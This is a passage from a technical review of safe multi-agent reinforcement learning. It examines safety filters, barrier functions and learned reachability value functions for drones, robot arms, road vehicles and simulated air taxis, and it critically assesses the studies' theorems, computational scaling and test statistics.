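The proof compares two learning problems. In one, the agent may propose anything and the filter corrects it. In the other, the agent may choose only safe actions. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter returns for proposal a in state s, r the immediate reward, W the best future reward from the next state s′, and β the factor that discounts future rewards. The two problems have the same solution because

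max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + β·E W(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + β·E W(s′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and never returns an unsafe one, so both sides choose from the same set of executed actions. For example, if safe braking runs from 0.5 to 1 and the policy may propose anything from 0 to 1, the executed braking runs from 0.5 to 1.

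The theorem shows that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter, provided that it still explores enough, but it does not cover how long convergence takes. It is therefore compatible with the Berkeley and MIT ablation, where phasing the filter in worked better than using it from the start. That experiment had a fixed training budget, and a curriculum can help a learner reach a good policy sooner even if the learner would eventually have reached one without it.

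The Berkeley and MIT system also fails to meet most of the theorem's conditions. Its barrier filter slows drones earlier than safety requires. Some training episodes start outside the safe set, and the filter changes during the curriculum. Each agent also faces other agents whose policies are still changing. A pairwise filter cannot always keep three agents safe together.

Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available, which for a barrier filter means one with a high gain. But permissive filters leave less room for error, as the switching filter's failures on the simulated four-legged robot showed. The theorem doesn't account for this trade-off because it assumes a perfect filter.

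Oh and colleagues used imperfect filters in their experiments. A simulated car learned either to drive to a goal among pillars or to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They first trained a fallback policy to avoid failure, together with a value function that estimates whether a state is safe. One filter used this estimate. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to rest.

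The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. The other filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two comparison methods without filters. The policies trained with filters earned at least as much reward as the comparison policies. The simulation-based filter also sped up learning on the circle task, probably because it ruled out attempts that would have ended at the wall. It made little difference on the goal task because the shortest route was often already safe. An air taxi cannot stop in the air, so it would need a different manoeuvre that stays safe indefinitely.

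### Training against an opponent

With several learners, one agent's best action depends on what the others do. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the competitive case in *Turning Safety into Competence*. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was moving faster towards the other is at fault for a collision.

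The researchers extend the optimality result to such games using the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe policies. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, it could also gain in the filtered game by proposing the same actions, because the filter would let them through. This would contradict the equilibrium of the filtered game.

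The result covers only perfect filters and opponents that restrict themselves to safe actions. The researchers' own filters were learned approximations, each trained against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. The researchers then trained the two task policies against each other, and sometimes against earlier versions, with the filters in place. The task policies received no information about the filters and no penalty when the filters corrected their actions.

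In a simulated tournament, policies trained with the filter in place won 76.5% of their games, while the best of eight comparison policies won 56%. Four of the eight were trained for safety by ending the episode at a violation, applying a fixed or adaptive penalty, or limiting expected violations. The other four were those four policies with the filter added only for the tournament.

The researchers also ran an uneven version of the game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends. Adding the filter after training had these effects on the percentage of games won:

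| Safety method in training | Even game: without filter | Even game: filter added | Attack and defence: without filter | Attack and defence: filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

In the even game, adding the filter raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that a filter alone doesn't make a policy competent, because a policy that never trained with it keeps proposing unsafe actions and triggering corrections. Their attack-and-defence results support this more strongly than the figures they stress. In that game, adding the filter lowered three of the four win rates by 10 to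 22 points, while the policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games.

The policy trained with the filter was also hard to exploit. Its strongest opponent won only 11% more of their games than it lost, while each comparison policy had an opponent that won at least 54% more than it lost. Some of these opponents had no filter, so the advantage extended beyond the careful opponents that the theorem covers. But any player who breaks a safety rule in this game loses immediately, so even an unfiltered opponent has an incentive to learn some caution.

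The filtered policy still violated a safety rule in about 10% of even games, which is far too often for aircraft. On a real robot facing a human, it succeeded in seven of ten attacks and seven of ten defences, and stayed safe in eight of the attacks and nine of the defences. The next-best policy succeeded in five attacks and six defences, but with ten trials of each, the difference is too small to mean much. One comparison policy stayed safe in every defence but never stopped the human, because it wandered across the field.

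### Learning skills under barrier constraints

A designer can build the constraints into the learned controller instead of correcting a finished proposal. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated road traffic with a hierarchy of two policies. The upper policy chooses a *skill*, a short manoeuvre with a starting condition, an end condition and a time limit, and the lower policy carries it out. When a vehicle finishes a skill or runs out of time, it chooses another without waiting for the other vehicles.

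At every step, the lower policy solves a quadratic program that includes a barrier condition for each nearby vehicle. A neural network sets the weights in the program's objective and the barrier gains. The training software calculates how the solution changes with these settings, so the network can learn them from reward.

This puts the filter inside the policy, where aliasing does the most harm. Learning the gains should reduce the problem. When a barrier condition is binding, the network cannot push the action past it by changing the cost, but it can still influence the action by changing the gain, which moves the condition. For the two drones 3.5 metres apart in the lane, raising the gain from 1 to 2 removes the need to brake.

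Ahmad and colleagues say their method guarantees safety during both training and use. Their theorem shows that vehicles that start safe remain safe as long as the barrier conditions hold, but not that the program can always satisfy all of these conditions within the vehicles' limits. With several neighbours, the program may have no solution. The Berkeley and MIT filter avoids this failure by handling one neighbour at a time.

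In simulations of five road layouts with 15 to 40 vehicles, 97% to 99% of vehicles reached their destinations without crashing or leaving the road. The best comparison method in each layout achieved 11% to 85%. The comparison methods had no barrier constraints and no model of the vehicle, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the hierarchy alone. Penalties again proved unreliable. In the bottleneck layout, one comparison method succeeded 9% of the time with the standard safety penalty, 58% with five times that penalty and 18% with ten times.

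The researchers tested the parts of their design by removing them. When each vehicle chose its skills at random, success in the bottleneck fell from 99% to 65%, even with the barrier constraints in place. Coordination therefore matters here, as it does for the drones. Not all of the failures were crashes, because a vehicle also fails if it gets stuck for too long. Replacing the lower policy with a controller that had no barrier constraints reduced success to zero in four layouts and to 14% in the fifth.

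They also tried a single policy without the hierarchy, and it failed completely in every layout. This is weaker evidence for the hierarchy than it seems, because the comparison methods have no skill hierarchy either, and some of them reached 85% on the roundabout, though with longer training and more than 2,000 hours of prior driving experience.

Ahmad and colleagues also use a curriculum, but they vary the traffic instead of the safety rule. In the intersection and roundabout layouts, they change the vehicle arrival rate in stages and keep the barrier conditions in force throughout. By contrast, Choi and colleagues leave their agents without a filter for half of training. Varying the traffic would be better suited to training on real vehicles, where early collisions are not acceptable.

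The hierarchy also allows skills learned on one road to be reused on another. When the researchers trained the skills at the intersection and then trained only a new upper policy for the merging road, 96% of vehicles succeeded, compared with 99% when they trained both policies for that road.

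## Keeping the computation affordable as agents are added

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 pairs for 8 agents and 190 for 20. The amount of computing a layered system needs depends on how many of those pairs each of its calculations has to cover.

### What each part costs

The longest computation, the pairwise value function, takes the same time for any number of identical agents. Any two air taxis follow the same relative equations of motion, so the table that Choi and colleagues computed within an hour works for every pair in the fleet. A mixed fleet needs a table for each kind of pair. Three types of vehicle need six tables under the cooperative assumption and nine under the worst-case assumption, where it matters which of the two vehicles has to escape.

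Symmetry reduces the computation further. Chen and colleagues train their value function for two identical robot arms on only half of the states, because mirror-image situations have the same value. The table for the air taxis could also be halved, because swapping left and right for both taxis does not affect whether they can avoid each other.

During flight, each agent looks up its margin with every neighbour in range. Each look-up interpolates between the corners of one grid cell, which has 16 corners for the drones' four variables. The required separation limits how many neighbours can be in range. About 260 drones spaced half a metre apart would fit within 4 metres of an agent, though real traffic is much sparser. The agent then solves one small quadratic program for its most urgent neighbour.

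A filter that enforces the barrier conditions of all pairs at once takes far more computation. Gadipudi and colleagues timed one that also covers obstacles and walls. It took 0.3 milliseconds for 3 agents and 16.9 milliseconds for 20, about a third of the 50 milliseconds between commands. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of pairs, the filter would use the whole interval at about 34 agents and would take about 47 seconds for 1,024 agents, which form more than half a million pairs. A central computer would also have to collect every agent's state and proposed action before running the filter.

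| Part | When it runs | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise value function | Once, before flight | Constant for identical agents |
| Margin look-ups | Every command | With the number of neighbours in range |
| Policy network | Every command | Fixed size; computation grows with neighbours in range |
| Filter for one neighbour | Every command | Constant for each agent |
| Joint filter | Every command | With the number of pairs in the team, or faster |

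Gadipudi and colleagues' policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per agent at every team size they tested. For 3 agents, the joint filter is therefore faster than the network. For 20 agents, one processor would need 12 milliseconds to run the policies one after another, not much less than the filter needs. The policy saves much time only if each agent has its own processor or one computer evaluates all the agents together. In the flight tests, a laptop evaluated five drones together and computed their actions in 0.60 milliseconds.

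### What happens to safety in larger teams

The pairwise filter needs little computation because it leaves out conflicts among three or more agents. The number of groups in which those conflicts can occur grows faster than the number of pairs, from 56 groups of three with eight agents to 1,140 with 20.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, measured a similar problem for a simulated car among fixed round obstacles. One of their comparison methods computes a value for each obstacle separately and keeps the smallest, much as the pairwise filter keeps the smallest margin. Even with accurate grid values for each obstacle, this method classified some unsafe states as safe in every setting with more than one obstacle. In dead ends formed by several obstacles, 1.3% of runs that started from states it classified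 as safe ended in a collision.

For the robot arms, computation and safety can scale differently with the number of arms. Each arm plans on its own under the worst-case assumption, using the same learned pairwise function for every other arm.

| Arms | All reach their goals | Collision | Neither | Mean planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 2% | 6% | 36 ms |
| 3 | 86% | 5% | 9% | 41 ms |
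| 5 | 66% | 8% | 26% | 43 ms |

Planning time rose by about a fifth, while the collision rate quadrupled and many more trials ended with neither a collision nor success. The extra arms stood around a central one, so the workspace became more crowded as the team grew, and the results do not separate the effect of crowding from that of team size. With five arms, a central planner that planned for all of them together took 1.8 seconds, and the arms collided in 68% of trials, compared with 62% when they ignored each other.

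The worst-case assumption also did not prevent every collision. In a harder test with two different arms, 6% of trials ended in a collision when both arms used the planner, and 39% did when one arm ignored the other. Some of the collisions in the second case were probably unavoidable, because the arm that ignored its neighbour could hit the neighbour's fixed base.

### Learning the value function

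Two six-joint arms have twelve state variables, far too many for a grid. A neural network can replace the table by taking the state and the time as inputs and returning an estimate of V. The usual training method is DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, write its training error as the sum of two terms:

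- At the final time T, |V(s, T) − dist(s)|, the error in the starting condition.
- At all times, λ·|∂V/∂t + min{0, H(s, ∇V)}|, the amount by which the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, called the *residual*.

The weight λ balances the two terms. The training program draws random states and times, computes the network's derivatives, and adjusts the network to reduce both terms. It starts at the final time and works backwards, and does not require the true value of V.

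This training can fail in ways that small test problems do not reveal. For the two six-joint arms, a planner that used the original DeepReach function collided in 34% of trials, as often as a planner that ignored the other arm. When Chen and colleagues trained the network to learn only the difference between V and the current distance, the rate fell to 3%. On a three-variable problem with a known solution, the two versions had almost the same error, 0.015 and 0.014.

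### Why a small residual can hide an unsafe state

A function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be badly wrong. Suppose a vehicle flies at 1 metre per second towards a long straight wall and can only slide sideways, at up to 1 metre per second. If it starts d metres from the wall, it will be d − τ metres away after τ seconds, however it slides. Now add a ridge along the line y = 0, where y is the sideways position:

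W = d − τ + max(0, τ − |y|)

W is correct at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation everywhere except on its creases. Beside the ridge at y = 0, sliding towards the ridge raises W at 1 metre per second, which cancels the effect of approaching the wall. On the ridge itself, no slide raises W, but random training points almost never fall exactly there. For a vehicle at y = 0, half a metre from the wall, W gives a smallest distance of half a metre over the next second, but the vehicle actually hits the wall after half a second.

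Jang and Xiao prove that, when there is no opponent, such errors can only make the computed value too high. This holds for any function without jumps or infinite slopes that is correct at the final time and satisfies the equation almost everywhere. The result applies to the cooperative value of a pair because both agents act as one controller. However, a trained network also has small residuals everywhere, so in practice its values can be too high or too low.

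Their remedy replaces the equation with two inequalities:

- W never exceeds the current margin, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle.
- Wherever W is zero or more, the best available action keeps W from falling as time runs on.

If both conditions hold, every state with W ≥ 0 is safe, because a vehicle that always takes the best action keeps W from falling, and its distance from the obstacles cannot drop below W. Training pushes W as high as the conditions allow, so the learned safe set grows towards the true one from inside.

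The network's last layer subtracts a non-negative amount from the current margin, so the network satisfies the first condition apart from a small smoothing error. Only a penalty enforces the second condition, so violations can remain. In the wall example, a vehicle at y = 0 stays on the crest, where W falls by 1 metre per second. Over one second the violation adds up to 1 metre, which equals the error in W. Jang and Xiao prove that the accumulated violation along such a path is always at least as large as the error.

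Violations can occupy a small part of the state space, so the training program searches for them. It scans 4,096 random configurations of the car and its obstacles, moves from these towards larger violations, and adds the 64 worst cases to the training data. The second condition failed in 0.08% of 2 million new test configurations, compared with 0.22% without the search. Using more random points without the search reduced the rate only to 0.16%.

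Jang and Xiao tested their method in nine settings with at most six obstacles near the car. They found no collisions, and within the accuracy of their grid reference, the method classified no unsafe state as safe. The learned set covered 97% to 99.9% of the truly safe states. Each of the six comparison methods misclassified unsafe states or caused collisions in at least one setting.

In more crowded settings, the software merges obstacles into larger circles until six remain. This lowered coverage to between 86% and 94%. One crowded scene still had 784 grid points wrongly classified as safe. All of them involved merged obstacles larger than any in training, and a separate range check flagged them.

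The method also worked on a ten-variable quadrotor, which collided in at most 0.16% of the runs that started from supposedly safe states. But with dense obstacles, the learned set covered only 79% of a reference set of safe states. Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee, and their obstacles are stationary.

Three air taxis need nine variables, one fewer than this quadrotor, so learning a value function for groups of three looks feasible. The learned function would account for three-way conflicts that the pairwise table leaves out, but it would be less accurate than the table.

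### Checking a learned function by simulation

Simulations that start from supposedly safe states can expose errors in a learned function. If too many runs fail, engineers can raise the threshold for calling a state safe and test the smaller set that remains. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the set that passes this test, called the *verified volume*. At most 1% of the states in this set lead to a violation, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰.

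In one of their tests, two cars approach each other in a passage partly blocked by a stranded vehicle. One car has to give way early for both to reach their goals within eight seconds. The learned function classified 4.99% of all states as safe, and the verified volume was 3.76%. Both figures are low because the cars cannot succeed from most random states, for instance because one faces away from its goal. From realistic starting positions, the cars failed in only 286 of 100,000 runs.

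The check matters most when a learned function classifies far too many states as safe. For a 13-variable quadrotor flying through a gate, a comparison method based on reinforcement learning classified 68% of states as safe, but the check verified none of that volume. The function from Feng and colleagues classified 3.73% of states as safe, and 3.65% of all states passed the check.

The training method does not use the network's gradients, which are hard to learn accurately near sharp boundaries. To find the best action, the program sets one control at a time to its upper and lower limits, simulates one step at each limit, and compares the resulting values. Two air taxis with two controls each would need eight of these simulations. The program also gives extra weight to errors that classify a failing state as safe.

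A verified volume gives a weaker guarantee than an exact value function, because the 1% limit is an average over the whole set. If the failures cluster in one region and a task policy often flies there, the policy will fail more than 1% of the time. Under the worst-case assumption, the result also depends on how well the simulated opponent plays.

### A policy tested with a thousand agents

In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) train a policy with 8 agents and 8 obstacles and test it in simulation with 256 and 1,024 agents. They train the policy together with two other networks, a barrier function that depends on an agent's neighbours and a value function for reaching the goal.

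The policy learns to imitate a formula that combines an action towards the goal with an action away from danger. The second action gets only as much weight as is needed to satisfy the barrier condition, which is zero if the first action already satisfies it. Agents therefore don't have to solve an optimisation problem in flight. The policy needs about 1.5 megabytes of memory per agent and runs in a few milliseconds on a small onboard computer.

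The theorem behind the formula requires a valid barrier function, but training only penalises violations of the barrier condition, so the learned function may not be valid. The evidence for safety therefore has to come from the large simulations. Wang and colleagues report that their method beats an earlier learned method at both team sizes, and that its lead grows as they add obstacles, mainly because the earlier method gets worse quickly. They don't report that the runs were free of collisions.

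Their measure, the *safety rate*, is the share of agents that avoid all collisions during a run. At a safety rate of 99%, about ten of 1,024 agents collide in each run. Gadipudi and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of episodes with any collision. Under their policies, agents collided in 3.3% of episodes with 20 agents in random layouts. If two agents were involved each time, the same results would give a safety rate of about 99.7%.

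### Training with a joint filter and then removing it

Gadipudi and colleagues run the joint filter only during training, when the team is small and a central computer has access to every agent's state. Removing the filter afterwards is risky because of action aliasing, and because a policy trained under a filter has not been trained to handle near collisions. They address these two problems separately.

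To deal with aliasing, the policy learns only from the actions that the agents executed. The algorithm, implicit Q-learning, trains a critic to predict the future reward of each recorded safe action. A second network estimates what the better recorded actions achieve in each situation. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose predicted reward exceeds this estimate. Raising an action's predicted reward by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20, up to a cap. The program also gives actions that the filter corrected up to six times the weight.

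This choice also saves computation. Many other algorithms depend on the outcomes of new actions sampled from the policy, so they would have to run the joint filter on each sample. Gadipudi and colleagues estimate that this would add about 3 seconds to every training step. Over the 300,000 steps they use for three agents, the delay would exceed ten days.

Learning from executed actions reduces collisions but does not eliminate them. With three agents that control their acceleration, four obstacles and no filter, a policy trained this way collided in 8% of episodes, compared with 98% for a policy that a standard algorithm trained on the proposed actions. With 16 agents, both policies collided in every episode.

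The researchers then add states that filtered training almost never reaches. The program takes a recorded scene and places agents within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another agent, heading towards it. It then uses the filter to correct the action of a simple goal-seeking controller, and trains the policy to output the corrected action. No agent moves, so no collision can occur. These artificial states make up 40% of the examples used for imitation, and the rest are recorded states, half of them with small random changes. With this addition, the policy had no collisions in episodes with three agents and collided in 7% of episodes with 16.

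### How an imitation error becomes lost separation

The main safety bound applies to *single integrators*, agents that set their velocity directly and can therefore stop instantly. Stopping satisfies every pair's barrier condition at the same time, so leaky corners don't occur, and the joint filter always has a solution as long as the agents start with enough separation.

Let h be the distance between two agents minus the distance that the filter maintains. The barrier condition allows h to fall at a rate of at most αh, where α is the gain. Let ν be the amount by which the unfiltered policy exceeds this rate. With a time Δt between commands, the margin after one step satisfies

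next h ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h − Δt·ν

In the experiments, α is 3 per second and Δt is 0.05 seconds. Suppose two agents start at h = 0 and the policy exceeds the allowed rate by 0.3 metres per second at every step. The first step can lower h by 0.015 metres. The condition then requires the agents to recover 15% of that loss during the second step, so the total loss after two steps is at most 0.028 metres instead of 0.030. The loss approaches 0.1 metres, where the 15% recovery cancels the new error. In general, if ν never exceeds a limit, the loss never exceeds that limit divided by α, however long the flight lasts.

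The filter keeps the agents' centres 0.5 metres apart, and the agents touch when their centres are 0.3 metres apart, so a loss of 0.1 metres does not cause a collision. Two agents are safe from each other as long as ν stays below 0.6 metres per second. The margin for obstacles is only 0.075 metres, which lowers the limit to 0.225 metres per second, so the same error of 0.3 metres per second could drive an agent into an obstacle.

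Imitating the filter more closely reduces ν. For two agents, ν is at most √2 times the difference between the policy's joint action and the filter's, so a difference of 0.21 metres per second keeps ν below 0.3. The policy cannot copy the filter exactly, because the filter's output depends on the neighbour's proposed action, which the policy does not observe. Exact imitation is unnecessary, however, because no two agents collide if each exceeds its own half of the allowed closing rate by less than 0.3 metres per second. Each agent can check its half without knowing what the other plans to do.

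These bounds require ν to stay below the limit at every step, whereas training only reduces its average. To turn the average into a probability of collision, Gadipudi and colleagues add a *coverage assumption*: the flying policy visits no group of states more than C times as often as the imitation examples do. If this holds, the probability that a given margin is used up at a given step is at most

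C · (average of ν²) / (αρ)²

where ρ is the margin, 0.2 metres for pairs and 0.075 for obstacles.

The bound is loose. For one policy with five agents, the researchers measured a typical ν of 0.05 metres per second and, for obstacles, a C of at most 0.83. These figures give a probability of up to 4% at each step, which adds up to more than 100% after 25 steps, or just over a second, but the policy collided in only 0.7% of episodes. With 16 agents, the typical ν rose to 0.17, which is still below both limits, yet 16.3% of episodes ended in a collision.

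### Results without the filter

The main bound does not cover agents that control their acceleration, such as drones and air taxis. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a separate bound for these agents, but its allowance for errors from holding each action constant between commands can use up most of the margin. They therefore rely on experiments to judge safety for these agents.

The study's policies that observe only nearby agents and obstacles had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Of these, 1,200 had three agents and 600 had a single agent among obstacles, although the study's summary describes them all as multi-agent. Half of the episodes used velocity control and half used acceleration control.

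Policies that observed the whole scene collided more often than the local policies. With three agents and four obstacles, they collided in 7.3% of episodes under velocity control and 8.3% under acceleration control, always with obstacles. They went through narrow gaps where the local policies waited, and more of their agents reached their goals (98.9% to 99.7%, compared with 93.4% to 95.4% for the local policies).

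Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two versions also use different networks. With unlimited range, the local policy's network also had no collisions when there were three agents. The type of network therefore probably explains more of the difference than the sensing range does.

The larger-team tests used acceleration control and policies trained with three agents. No collisions occurred with up to eight agents. In random layouts, collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes with up to 16 agents and in 3.3% with 20. The coverage assumption offers little support for these tests, because an agent trained in a group of three never sees more than two neighbours.

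Results with three agents also did not predict which policies would work with larger teams. The researchers varied how much weight training gave to imitating the filter, and every version avoided collisions in the three-agent tests. With 16 agents, the version with the most weight on imitation had collisions in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 36% for the version with the least.

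## Testing the system in simulation and in flight

Test results depend on how demanding the traffic is, as Gadipudi and colleagues found with 16 agents, and on what the researchers count.

### What to measure and what to hold fixed

Bad behaviour can score well on any single measure. Drones that never take off have no near collisions, and drones that ignore each other may arrive early. Testers need several measures at once:

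| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions | How often two agents are closer than the required separation | Agents that stay away from their goals have few |
| Filter interventions | How often, and by how much, the filter changes a proposal | Light traffic needs few, whatever the policy |
| Crowding | How often an agent has several neighbours within its conflict range | It falls when agents avoid shared waypoints |
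| Travel time | How long a trip takes | Trips that never finish may be capped or left out |
| Tasks finished | Goals or waypoints reached | It does not reflect how close the agents came |

Choi and colleagues report all of these except filter interventions. Those would help distinguish a policy that avoids near collisions by keeping its distance from one that flies at the edge of the pairwise safe set and relies on the filter to stay inside. The second policy is more exposed to errors in the value table and to actions held too long between commands.

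A count of near collisions also doesn't show how serious they were. Two air taxis 1,490 feet apart count the same as two that touch, so the smallest separation in each run is worth reporting too.

Testers have to change one layer at a time to learn what it contributes. They can fly the same trained policy with and without the filter to measure the filter's effect, or keep the filter and replace the policy with a simple controller to measure the policy's effect. The Berkeley and MIT ablation instead isolates the effect of the training method. The study reports no flights or simulations of its own policies with the filter off, so its results don't show how many near collisions the filter prevents.

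### Eight drones and three kinds of barrier

Choi and colleagues compared their system with two other methods of keeping simulated drones apart, one that learns its barrier function from experience and one that uses a barrier function written by hand.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) introduced DG-PPO, the learned method, in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. It needs no equations of motion. During training, the program runs the current policy and records the worst safety score each agent later reaches. A neural network learns to predict this score from the agent's observations. The prediction resembles the safety value function but assumes the agents will follow their current policy rather than the best possible manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact prediction would be a valid barrier function.

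The program then uses the predictions to train the policy. Training improves the task reward when an action satisfies the barrier condition and reduces the violation when it doesn't. After training, the policy is used in flight without a filter to correct its actions.

The hand-written alternative is an *exponential control barrier function*, which combines distance and closing speed. For two drones d metres apart in the narrow lane, closing at c metres per second, it could be

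B = k(d − 0.5) − c

where k is a constant that the designer chooses. Unlike plain distance, this B responds to braking immediately. But at the edge of its safe set, where B = 0, it requires total braking of kc. With k = 1 per second and both drones at full speed, that is 2 metres per second squared, and the drones can supply only 1. With k = 0.5 the drones can always brake hard enough, but at full speed they have to stay 4.5 metres apart where the value function allows 2.5. The designer has to choose between a barrier that may demand impossible braking and one that wastes space. Choi and colleagues do not report the constants they used.

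All three methods were trained with four drones, each with a single goal, in a 3-metre arena. The tests used a 6-metre arena, with 25 runs for four drones and 25 for eight. In the eight-drone tests, the starts and goals were arranged in two parallel lines, in random order. If the starts form one line and the goals the other, an average of 14 of the 28 pairs of drones have to cross paths.

| Method | Goals reached, 4 drones | Near collisions, 4 drones | Goals reached, 8 drones | Near collisions, 8 drones |
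|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 96% | 0.04% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Exponential barrier | 100% | 0% | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The near-collision figures are percentages of the recorded trajectory data, not of runs, and the share of runs with a near collision must have been much higher. DG-PPO's figure is 9.1%, with a spread of 2.7. If that spread is the standard deviation across the 25 runs, at most two runs can have been free of near collisions, because more zeros would have made the spread larger. On the same assumption, at least 11 runs with the exponential barrier, which had a spread of 10.7, must have contained a near collision.

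The study doesn't label its spreads, but the goal figures support this reading. With four drones, DG-PPO's result is 96%, with a spread of 11.8. These would be the mean and standard deviation if one run missed two goals, two runs missed one each and the other 22 missed none.

The layered method had no bad runs in 25, while DG-PPO had at least 23, and chance can't explain that gap. It is harder to tell whether the comparison is fair, because the layered method computes its filter from the same equations of motion that the simulated drones obey, while DG-PPO has to learn everything from experience. The result therefore shows how much an exact model helps, but not which method would do better if the model were wrong.

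DG-PPO also has no filter during the test, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its learned barrier from the effect of having no correction in flight. Its policy may also have had less practice at the task. Choi and colleagues gave DG-PPO and their own policy 10 million environment steps each, but DG-PPO needs one kind of practice run to improve the policy and another to learn the barrier. If the 10 million steps cover both, its policy practised the task about half as much as theirs.

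In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues found that close to 100% of agents stayed safe in teams of three, and that safety remained high in teams of five and seven. They counted an agent as safe only if it stayed safe for the whole run, which is a stricter measure than the percentage of time it was safe. The failure with eight drones may therefore have come from using a policy trained on a smaller team, and training with eight might have reduced it.

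The exponential barrier is a closer match because it also uses the model. It is unclear from the published description whether the two filters corrected the same policy and whether the exponential one also handled one neighbour at a time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in a separate experiment. When they replaced their learned barrier with the plain safety constraint in a task where agents move an object together, the share of safe agents fell by about 15%.

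### How much zero near collisions can prove

Choi and colleagues write that only their method "guarantees 100% safety" as the number of agents grows. Twenty-five clean runs can't support that.

Suppose each run has a probability p of containing a near collision, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

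p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the risk per run |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

A system that fails in one run out of nine would complete 25 runs without a failure about once in twenty attempts. Gadipudi and colleagues ran 1,800 episodes without a failure, which puts a much lower upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound is still far above the rate passengers would expect of an aircraft.

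Twenty-five runs are enough to show that one method is far safer than another in the same test, but not that either is safe. The bound also reflects only variation in the starting positions. If each method produced a single trained policy, as seems to be the case here, the runs don't show how much retraining would have changed the result.

Testers can find failures faster by starting runs in dangerous positions, such as three drones near a leaky corner. However, the failure rate from those runs does not apply to ordinary traffic. To convert it, they would need to know how often ordinary traffic reaches those positions.

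### Air taxis around San Francisco Bay

The air taxi simulations are harder for the filter than the drone tests, because the taxis can't stop and receive only one command per second. The simulations are also closer to the intended use. Choi and colleagues based the traffic on a demand study in which each landing site serves 500 passengers an hour at peak, with four passengers per aircraft. The taxis fly at one altitude, through waypoints 3 to 4 kilometres apart.

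In the merging scenario, eight taxis leave different places at random times within 60 seconds and join a single corridor towards San Francisco. At cruising speed, a taxi takes eight seconds to cover the required separation of 1,500 feet, so eight taxis in single file need at least 56 seconds to enter the corridor, which leaves almost no slack unless their different routes spread them out.

In the crossing scenario, 16 taxis use two intersecting corridors, one from Fremont to San Francisco and one from Oakland to Redwood City. Choi and colleagues had a taxi leave every 75 to 105 seconds to cause congestion at the intersection.

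They tested three policies in 25 runs of each scenario:

| Scenario | Filter and penalty in training | Mean travel time | Near collisions | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, 8 taxis | Neither | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging, 8 taxis | Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging, 8 taxis | Filter and crowding penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing, 16 taxis | Neither | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
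| Crossing, 16 taxis | Filter only | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing, 16 taxis | Filter and crowding penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

Near collisions happened under every policy, even with the safety filter on. *Layered-Safe-MARL* labels all the policies in these runs "safety filtered", including the one trained without a filter. The study doesn't separate the possible causes, which include leaky corners and the one-second gap between commands. If positions were recorded only once per second, the record misses violations that began and ended between two commands.

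In the merging scenario, the full method cuts travel time by 225 seconds compared with the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. That is long enough to fly three and a half full circles at cruising speed. Fewer missed waypoints, and so fewer full turns, would explain much of the difference. The published results do not include the share of taxis that reached their goals, or how the average treats any that didn't.

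The safety gain depends on the scenario. In the merging scenario, the near-collision percentage falls by more than half. In the crossing scenario, it is 0.056% against 0.058%, a difference too small to be meaningful in 25 runs, so almost all of the gain there is in time.

#### Why a percentage of time is not a risk per flight

The percentages in the table don't measure how likely a near collision is on one trip, which is what a passenger would want to know. They depend on how long each near collision lasts and how long the trip is.

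Two taxis flying head-on through the same point at cruising speed are less than 1,500 feet apart for eight seconds. Eight one-second violations in eight different runs would add the same amount to the percentage. The percentage also depends on trip length, so adding an hour of cruising through empty sky to every route would make it much smaller without preventing any near collisions.

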